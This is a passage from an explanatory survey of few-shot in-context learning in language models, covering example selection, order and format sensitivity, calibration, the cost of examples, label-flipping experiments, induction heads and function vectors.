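Their remedy, called KATE, picks different examples for each question. A smaller model turns every labelled input into a list of numbers, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. KATE does the same with the new question and puts the labelled inputs with the closest lists in the prompt. On Natural Questions this raised GPT-3's score from 28.6% with random examples to 41.6%, and on WebQuestions from 41.0% to 50.2%. Both of KATE's scores are higher than those of the fine-tuned T5 model that had beaten GPT-3 on these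 datasets in 2020.

Some of this gain comes from looking up answers. One test question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, and KATE's examples for it include nearly the same question, with an answer that mentions the Persian style. Copying the answer of the nearest stored question, without using GPT-3, was right 24% of the time on Natural Questions. But copying can't explain the whole gain. On the task of describing a table in a sentence, copying scored 14.1 BLEU, compared with 28.4 for random examples and 40.3 for KATE.

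KATE needs a large stock of labelled examples to choose from. Natural Questions supplied about 79,000, and the score fell when Liu and colleagues made the stock smaller. Few-shot prompting was supposed to make such datasets unnecessary. Examples from a related dataset can sometimes be used instead. On the longer film reviews in the IMDB dataset, examples retrieved from SST-2 raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.0%.

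### Ordering the examples

The same examples can also work well in one order and badly in another. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four SST-2 examples and tried every order of each set on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With one pair of examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

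Trying every order becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Four examples have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and eight have 40,320.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that an order of examples that works well on one model does not always work well on another. They ran all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the second largest. The rankings of the orders on the largest GPT-3 and on the 2.7-billion-weight version were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

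On easy tasks, larger models' scores varied less with the order of the examples. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was only 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, where the model has to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding examples raised the GPT-2 models' average score, but the order of the examples still made a large difference.

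### Formatting the examples

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. They wrote rules to generate formats a person might choose, varying the capitalization of field names such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. They measured accuracy on 53 tasks under different formats and called the difference between the best and worst accuracy the spread.

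The largest spread, which people often quote, was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights. The median spread, over ten random formats per task, was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, an instruction-trained successor to GPT-3, the maximum over a larger set of formats was 56 points and the median was 6.4. So format usually has a moderate effect but occasionally ruins a prompt's results, and a user can't tell which will happen by looking at the prompt.

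Even a moderate spread in scores across prompt formats can mislead people who compare models. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format.

Sclar and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores instead of a single score, and provide a program that estimates it. The program tests many formats on small batches of questions, then mostly retests those that look best or worst. Searching 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. The search also needs questions with known answers, and the experiments assumed 1,000 per task.

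### Label biases and contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues traced most of the instability, including the large effect of reordering two film reviews, to three biases that push a model towards certain answers regardless of the question.

GPT-3 is biased towards labels that occur often in the prompt. With a single example, it frequently repeats that example's label. This helps explain why the 2.7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one on DBPedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. GPT-3 is also biased towards labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it predicted "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half the test sentences were positive. A third bias is towards words that were common in its training text. On DBPedia it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist",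 although both categories were equally frequent.

The first two habits also affect free-form answers. When the model completed facts such as a person's place of birth, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, whereas 24.7% of the correct answers did. It overused the last example's answer about twice as much as the first's.

These biases mostly shift the model's scores by a similar amount for every question, and a shift like that is easy to measure and remove. Suppose that a label's score is proportional to a bias, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by the evidence in the new input. An input with no content, such as "N/A", gives no evidence for any label, so the scores it receives show the bias alone. Dividing by them leaves the evidence:

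corrected score of y ∝ P(y | examples, x) / P(y | examples, "N/A")

Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the empty input gets 0.7 for "Positive" and 0.3 for "Negative", and that a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. The uncorrected answer is "Positive". Dividing the review's scores by those of the empty input gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, or about 0.39 and 0.61 after rescaling to add up to 1. The answer changes to "Negative" because the review's "Positive" score was lower than the empty input's. With two labels, the correction here requires a score above 0.7 for "Positive" instead of one above 0.5. In one real prompt that the team examined, the best threshold was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy.

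The GPT-3 team used a similar correction for multiple-choice tests, but it relied on a bare cue without examples, so it removed only the advantage of common words. Contextual calibration keeps the examples in the prompt, so it also removes the bias they create.

The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 with four examples. Each cell contains the average accuracy over five random sets of examples, followed by the standard deviation.

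| Task | Uncorrected | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Entailment (CB) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| Facts (LAMA) | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

Calibration helps a great deal where the uncorrected model does badly, but hardly at all where it already does well. It takes little extra computation, since the program runs the empty input once per prompt and stores the result. It needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text. It also assumes that every label should get the same score on an empty input. That suits test sets with balanced classes, but if 95% of a company's incoming messages are harmless, some bias towards "harmless" is useful and removing it could make the results worse.

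Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy a lot but left large differences between example orders. This may be because shifting the threshold doesn't help when the model can't separate the two kinds of input with a given prompt. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that did somewhat better than contextual calibration on the open model BLOOM. With four examples, the averages were 71.7 without correction, 75.9 with contextual calibration and 78.5 with the new method.

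Lu and colleagues used the same symptom, lopsided answers, to choose an order without any extra labels. Their program puts the examples in each of the 24 orders and lets the model continue the text, which produces new inputs that resemble the real ones. It throws away the labels the model wrote for them, since these may be wrong. It then has the model classify all the invented inputs under each order, and computes the entropy of the answers:

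−Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. An even split between two labels gives an entropy of 1, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.29. The program ranks orders with high entropy above the others, on the theory that an order is bad if it makes the model answer "Positive" to almost every input.

This method improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across 11 classification datasets. On SST-2, the largest GPT-2's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the best orders, chosen using the test answers, reached 86.1%. The method assumes roughly balanced classes and works only for tasks with a fixed list of labels. It needs extra computation to generate and classify the invented inputs, though only once per set of examples.

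### Labelled data used to choose the prompt

Even contextual calibration involved a little tuning on labelled data. Using "the" as the neutral input raised one-example accuracy on SST-2 from 66.5% to 69.1%, while using "the man." raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged three neutral inputs because that worked best on AG News, then used the same three everywhere. They tuned far less than some other researchers, who had tested prompts on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and then described the result as learning from a handful.

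Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected to this practice in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They argue that any extra labelled data available for choosing a prompt should count towards the number of examples used, and that the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all the labelled data. They reserve the term "true few-shot learning" for the case where the user has only the few examples and must make every decision with them.

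To find out how much the extra data had helped, the researchers tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact. For each kind, they had five examples and an average of 12 wordings to choose from. One method they used to choose was cross-validation, which puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been the test case. They did this for every wording and picked the one with the best average. They also tried a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it.

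The wordings chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. In about 5% of cases, its choice for that model was 40% worse than the average wording.

More computation made little difference, and neither did using up to 40 examples with the models the team was able to test. I think the average wording gives the fairest estimate of what a user without spare labels can expect, since a careful search using only the examples improves on it very little. The best wording is a slightly unfair target because the team identified it using test accuracy, though researchers with large labelled sets had been doing something close to that.

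Fine-tuning on few examples has the same problem. Perez and colleagues used cross-validation to choose two training settings for a method that fine-tunes a smaller model on 32 examples. The selected settings averaged 73.0 on SuperGLUE, slightly less than the 73.9 for settings chosen at random, while the best settings reached 77.2.

A more recent experiment gives a rough estimate of how much labelled data it takes to find a good order for the examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tried up to 128 random orders on labelled development data and kept the best. On classification tasks, the chosen order reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order in the sample, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to pick it. The search had to be repeated for each task, because an order that was good for one set of maths problems was no better than a random one for another.

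### Paying for the examples on every call

Examples also make each call to the model longer. If a question takes 100 tokens and the prompt contains 16 examples of 100 tokens each, the model processes 1,700 tokens to answer one question. With a 30-token instruction instead of the examples, it would process 130. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, a million questions would cost $1,700 with the examples and $130 with the instruction. The longer prompt would also have filled 83% of GPT-3's context window.

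Caching removes much of the repeated work. GPT-3 and similar models process text from left to right, so the internal results for the examples don't depend on the question that follows. A program can compute these results once, store them and reuse them. In the case above, the model then has to process only 100 new tokens for each question, although it still has to use the stored results. Those results also take up memory. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, calculate that for GPT-3, the results for 32 long examples of 512 tokens each would take up over 144 gigabytes. By the same calculation, the 16 short examples would need about 14 gigabytes.

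Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A method like KATE changes the examples with every question, so the model has to process most of the prompt again. Users therefore have to choose between using the most relevant examples for each question and reusing the same examples to save computation.

The 2022 paper tests whether it is better to train the model on the examples than to put them in the prompt. Light, or parameter-efficient, fine-tuning changes or adds only a few weights, so each task doesn't need its own full copy of the model. The paper's method, T-Few, keeps the original weights fixed and learns small sets of numbers that strengthen or weaken some of the signals inside the model by multiplying them. For one task, these numbers take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the whole model.

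The team started from T0, a model with 11 billion weights that other researchers had trained on many tasks with written instructions. They trained T-Few on 20 to 70 examples per task, as many as GPT-3's prompts had contained, and compared it with GPT-3 on nine datasets that T0 had not been trained on.

| Method | Tokens processed per question | Arithmetic operations per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
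| GPT-3 with examples (typically 41) | 4,121 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 66.6% |
| T0 with no examples | 103 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 66.9% |
| T0 with T-Few | 103 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 72.4% |

T-Few was more accurate than GPT-3 and needed less than a thousandth of the computation per question. Training it took about half an hour on one graphics processor, cost around $2, and used about as much computation as GPT-3 uses to answer 20 few-shot questions.

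The examples account for only part of the thousandfold difference. GPT-3 processed 40 times as many tokens, and each token took about 32 times as much computation because the model is larger and has a different design. Caching would remove most of the factor of 40 but none of the factor of 32. The team estimates that caching would cut GPT-3's computation about 41-fold, and notes that this would still leave it far above T-Few's. A comparison on the same model would have shown a much smaller saving.

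The accuracy comparison has a weakness of the kind Perez and colleagues criticized, because the team designed T-Few by testing options on a smaller T0 with the same nine datasets. RAFT is a cleaner test. It consists of 11 practical classification tasks, each with 50 labelled examples and no other labelled data to tune on. With its settings unchanged, T-Few scored 75.8% on RAFT, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for a human baseline.

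By 2022, there was a strong case for light fine-tuning on a fixed task with many questions. But it requires access to the model's internals and someone who can run the training, and every change to the task means training again. Edits to a prompt take effect immediately, so prompting is more convenient for trying out ideas or for tasks that come up only a few times.

### Prompt sensitivity in models of 2025 and 2026

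Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples, at least on classification. Li and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. Reordering the examples gave a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, and replacing them gave about 2.3. Over ten random orders, a standard deviation of 2 points usually means a gap of about 6 between the best and the worst. On AG News, the average standard deviation for reordering was 2.7 points, while Lu and colleagues had measured between 7 and 12 for the GPT-2 models. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The figure for the largest GPT-3 was already 1.7, so most of the improvement seems to be in small models. GPT-5-nano, at 2.3 points, was no steadier than many of the other models Li and colleagues tested.

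Longer context windows also help on classification, because the order of the examples matters less when a prompt contains many of them. On reasoning tasks with worked solutions as examples, the order matters more as the number of examples grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found this by comparing five random orders on models with 14 billion weights, both ordinary models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

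The evidence on formatting is mixed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1, 24 for Qwen2.5 and 29 for Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

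But GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, so the question mark was an extreme case, and it accounts for more than half of the variance. Users who separate examples with line breaks, as most people do, avoid most of the problem, since the line break was among the best choices for the open models. Stating the separator in the prompt also raised Qwen2.5's score by 14 points.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspect that much of the prompt sensitivity researchers report comes from how they score the answers. They tried 12 wordings of the instructions and the answer format, without varying any examples. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when scored by the usual method of comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether the answers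 had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly reports that, in 140,000 outputs from four instruction-trained models, much of the effect of format on accuracy came from whether a program could parse the answer.

This is good evidence that many published sensitivity figures are too high as measures of what models know. It is less reassuring for users. When a company feeds a model's answers into other software, an answer the software can't read is a failure even if a person would accept it. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked the outputs for Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings, and only 52% of the hardest science questions did.

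Training on instructions seems to reduce prompt sensitivity without removing it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes to a prompt alter the way combinations of words influence a model's answer. Among 50 open models, the effects were smaller in instruction-trained models than in base models, and smaller in larger models. Adding examples to the prompt also reduced them, although examples introduce variation of their own. But these effects are changes inside the model that often occur even when its answer stays the same.

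*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which sensitivity to format fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but did not disappear. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that instruction-trained models still do worse on valid instructions phrased in unfamiliar ways. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that putting a passage after a multiple-choice question and its options, rather than before them, lowered accuracy almost as much in instruction-trained models (14.1 points) as in base models (14.7 points). Five examples recovered only about 3 points. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), reasoning models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash were given long lists of inputs and made errors that depended on the order of the items. Their written reasoning rarely went through every item, even though the prompt told them to.

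Finding a workable order or format for the examples has therefore become easier, especially for classification with a conventional layout and tolerant scoring. Confirming that a prompt works still takes labelled data. The examples are as long as before, and caching makes them cheaper to process only when they stay the same from one question to the next.

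## What a model takes from the examples

Examples in the prompt raised many of GPT-3's scores, but its developers, Brown and colleagues, did not know whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. They suggested that the training text may have contained the same task in the same form, the same task in another format, only a general skill such as answering questions, or nothing useful at all. They expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, because a few sentence pairs are not enough to teach a language, while unscrambling words seems more likely to be learned from the prompt.

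What a model takes from the examples affects how people should write prompts. If examples only identify a task, a good description could replace them, and no number of examples would teach the model a rule it doesn't already have.

### Recognising a known task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 is often not learning from its examples at all. They called the examples' main function "task location", meaning that the examples point to one of many tasks the model can already do. As evidence, they compared the BLEU scores of two prompts for translating French into English, using a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion weights. One prompt copied the format in the GPT-3 paper. The other had only "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it.

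| Prompt format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

The plain prompt without examples did better than ten examples in the original format. Adding one example to the plain prompt made the results worse, apparently because the model treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

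This shows that better wording can sometimes replace examples. It is weak evidence about other tasks, though, because translation is the task where everyone agreed that the skill comes from pretraining. The GPT-3 team had also reported 38.3 for its 13-billion-weight model with 64 examples, a setting that Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into a mathematical theory. Each document in the training text has some hidden property, which they call a concept, that governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt triggers the same process. For a finite list of possible tasks t, the model's prediction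 is

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(answer | t, prompt) × P(t | prompt)

The model makes a prediction for each task and weights it by how probable that task is, given the prompt. Examples change these weights.

Take their prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tasks are possible, giving a person's occupation (probability 0.8 before any examples) and giving the nationality (0.2). Each example is ten times as likely under the nationality task. The odds for nationality therefore go from 1 to 4 without examples to 10 to 4 with one and 100 to 4 with two. If "Polish" has probability 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.01 under the occupation task, the formula gives:

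| Examples | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The examples add no facts about Marie Curie and only make the right task more probable.

Prompts don't look like ordinary documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can between examples, and each such jump adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example carries more evidence about the task than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because their inputs also carry evidence about the task.

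To test the theory, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, much as it did for GPT-3. When the training text came from a single concept, the models did not learn to use examples. Examples also did not help when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the strongest form of the recognition view predicts. But a model trained on only five concepts is weak evidence about one trained on a large part of the web, where a seemingly new task may be a mixture of many familiar ones.

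Evidence also suggests that real models don't follow the theory exactly. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's prediction must stay the same on average when it receives one more example drawn from its own predictions. This is called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises experiments in which language models violated it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why examples help than at predicting what a model will output.

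### Random labels

If examples only identify the task, their answers shouldn't need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing each correct label in 16-example prompts with one drawn at random from the task's labels. A review describing a film as warm and funny might then have the label "negative".

They used 26 datasets, all of them classification or multiple choice. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and scored each in two ways, which they report as 12 models. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label. They tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the datasets.

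Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did much better than prompts with no examples. The team then changed other parts of the examples to see which ones helped.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | Falls by 0 to 5 points |
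| Inputs replaced with sentences from unrelated text | Usually falls by 3 to 16 points |
| Labels replaced with random English words | Falls by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to using no examples, or worse |

So the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the pattern of an input followed by a label. This fits GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where examples made clear that the answer was a single word. Min and colleagues concluded that the models they tested did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. They allowed that the models did learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the labels and format.

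The result surprised many researchers, but it is easy to overstate. When there are two possible labels, about half of randomly chosen labels are correct. When the team made every label wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10 points, although it stayed above the score without examples. Averages also hid differences between datasets. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. With direct scoring, several models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much further.

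Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied by measuring how fast accuracy falls as more labels become wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, so making every label wrong would lower it by about 31 points. The rate ranged from close to zero on some datasets, mostly those where the models barely managed the task even with correct labels, to 0.815 on a dataset of hate speech from an online forum. On that dataset, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points for GPT-J.

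Label imbalance explains part of the hate speech result. Most posts in that dataset share one label, so reversing the labels also reverses which label is common in the prompt, and models favour common labels. Yoo and colleagues checked this by putting equal numbers of each label in the prompt for unbalanced datasets. The slope shrank but did not disappear. It was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

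They also found that channel scoring, contextual calibration and a fuller description of the task made wrong labels less harmful. Min and colleagues had used channel scoring for many of their headline results and had averaged over datasets, which helps explain why the two teams reached different conclusions from similar experiments. Correct labels matter on some tasks, so recognition can't be the whole explanation.

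### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels give a model no consistent rule to follow. A more demanding test reverses every label, so that the examples teach a clear rule that contradicts the words' ordinary meaning. Another uses labels with no relevant meaning. For the review "A warm, funny film", the label could be:

| Kind of label | Label in the prompt | How the model can get the label right |
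|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Recognise the task or learn the rule |
| Random | Positive or Negative, by chance | Recognise the task |
| Flipped | Negative, for every positive review | Follow the examples against the usual meaning |
| Meaningless | Foo, for every positive review | Learn from the examples which label goes with which reviews |

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), written mostly by Google researchers, gave models 16 examples of each class with the labels flipped, but scored their answers against the original labels. A model that follows the flipped examples should therefore score below 50% on a task with two labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped labels every time would have given 9.7%, so it followed them often but not always. The original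 GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing.

The team concluded that the ability to override a word's usual meaning appears in large models. When the labels were flipped, the small models in the study barely changed their answers, while the largest PaLM model's score fell as low as 31%. The comparison between OpenAI's models is poor evidence, because their training differed and OpenAI had not published the sizes of the later ones. Google's PaLM models are a better test, since they had the same training data and differed only in size, at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

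Replacing the labels "negative" and "positive" with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" similarly hurt small models much more than large ones. With such labels, the two smaller PaLM models did no better than guessing on a set of inference problems, while the largest did much better.

The team also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. It scored higher than PaLM with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But it never scored clearly below 50% with flipped labels, so the extra training had made it harder for examples to override a label's ordinary meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) later supported the main finding that labels matter, reporting that flipped labels usually made the open models LLaMA and Falcon significantly worse.

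In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random labels and digits to measure two abilities separately. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, without using the link between them. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels. With random labels, a model can rely only on task recognition. To measure task learning, the researchers removed all description of the task and used digits as labels. Because digits carry some meaning (0 leans towards "negative"), they reassigned them for every test question.

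They ran GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of different sizes on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million weights given eight examples, but it hardly improved with larger models or more examples. With digits as labels, small models did badly however many examples they had, while large models improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and an OPT model with 66 billion weights did about as well with digits as with the correct words. The improvement was much smaller on natural language inference than on judging sentiment.

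These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size benefit from examples mainly by recognizing the task. Larger models also learn from the labels, which widens the performance gap between correct and random labels.

However, the "learning" here is fairly modest. A model that labels reviews 0 or 1 can already tell good reviews from bad ones and only has to find out which digit stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of recognition. The Google team came closer to testing whether models can learn a new rule. They had models classify lists of numbers by a linear formula, using meaningless labels, and found that large enough models could do it.

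The two abilities also seem to develop separately. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, compared versions of the same models saved at different points in pretraining and found that recognition and learning compete. Models did worse with examples when the competition was stronger. The researchers then combined two small models in a way that accounted for this competition, and together the two outperformed a model more than twice as large.

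### Induction heads

Experiments with labels examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers have looked inside the network for the parts that use the examples. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a series of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight and copy information from those with high weights to the current token.

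Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, these heads make B more probable. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", this takes two steps:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next one. The numbers for "sat" now include the information that "cat" came just before it.
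2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The head in the second step is the induction head. It needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a transformer with only one layer can't have an induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it is a simple way of learning something new from a prompt.

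Induction heads might also explain few-shot prompting if they can match similar items as well as identical ones. In a prompt with labelled reviews, such a head could find the reviews most like the new one and copy their labels. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the exact-match version in a small network trained on pairs of inputs and labels. One layer joins each input to its label, and the next finds the input that matches the new one and copies its label.

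Olsson and colleagues trained and examined 34 transformers. Induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as a sharp improvement in the models' use of earlier text. When a design change shifted the point at which the heads appeared, the improvement shifted with it. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the team called it preliminary and indirect.

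Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on artificial token sequences. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance level, and greatly weakened that of a model with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

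This evidence doesn't show that induction heads make few-shot prompts work. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That measure covers every use of earlier text, including repeating a name, so a model could improve on it without getting better at tasks specified by examples.

### Function vectors

A different set of heads seems to carry information about which task the examples show. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by repairing broken prompts. They gave GPT-J many prompts for a task such as producing antonyms, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, which destroyed the pattern, and put one head's recorded output back into the model as it read the shuffled prompt. The effect of a head is

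P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The team selected the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads that had the largest average effect over many tasks. Adding up these heads' recorded outputs for one task gives a list of numbers called the function vector for that task.

The team then added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed a word without any examples in the prompt. Average accuracy on six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translating words into French, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both comparisons include only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. When given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without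 the vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector seems to trigger a procedure that the later layers carry out, since adding it near the end of the network had little effect. This fits the recognition view well, because the vector acts like the name of a task that the rest of the model can already do. But the experiment used familiar tasks, so it doesn't show whether a vector can carry a rule new to the model.

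Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled either induction heads or the heads that produce function vectors, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, which had made earlier experiments hard to interpret, so they also ran tests that spared the top heads of the other kind. In these tests, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered it considerably, and the difference grew with model size.

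In the models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads had the larger effect on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Both sets of results can be right because the two teams measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training, while none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the copying mechanism helps a model develop the more abstract one.

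A function vector also depends on the format of the questions it comes from, not just the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from questions in different formats. In models with up to 72 billion weights, a relation's vector from open questions was almost unrelated to its vector from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different relations in the same format were much more alike.

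One of their tests on Llama 3.1 shows the consequences. The researchers had the model continue "salty" and added an antonym vector. When the vector came from open questions in English, the probability of "sweet" rose by 56 percentage points. When it came from multiple-choice questions, the vector reproduced the format of the examples instead of the antonym, and the probability of an opening bracket rose by 53 points.

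Opiełka and colleagues did find other heads that represent the relation in much the same way in every format. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" whichever format they came from, though usually by less. But almost none of these heads were among those that drive performance on prompts with examples. So the model has a fairly general representation of "antonym", but what it uses to follow the examples is tied to their format. This may be one reason changing a prompt's layout can change the answers so much.

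### The comparison with gradient descent

Another theory is that in-context learning amounts to a form of ordinary training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors. In this theory, a transformer reading a prompt does the equivalent of such a step without changing its weights.

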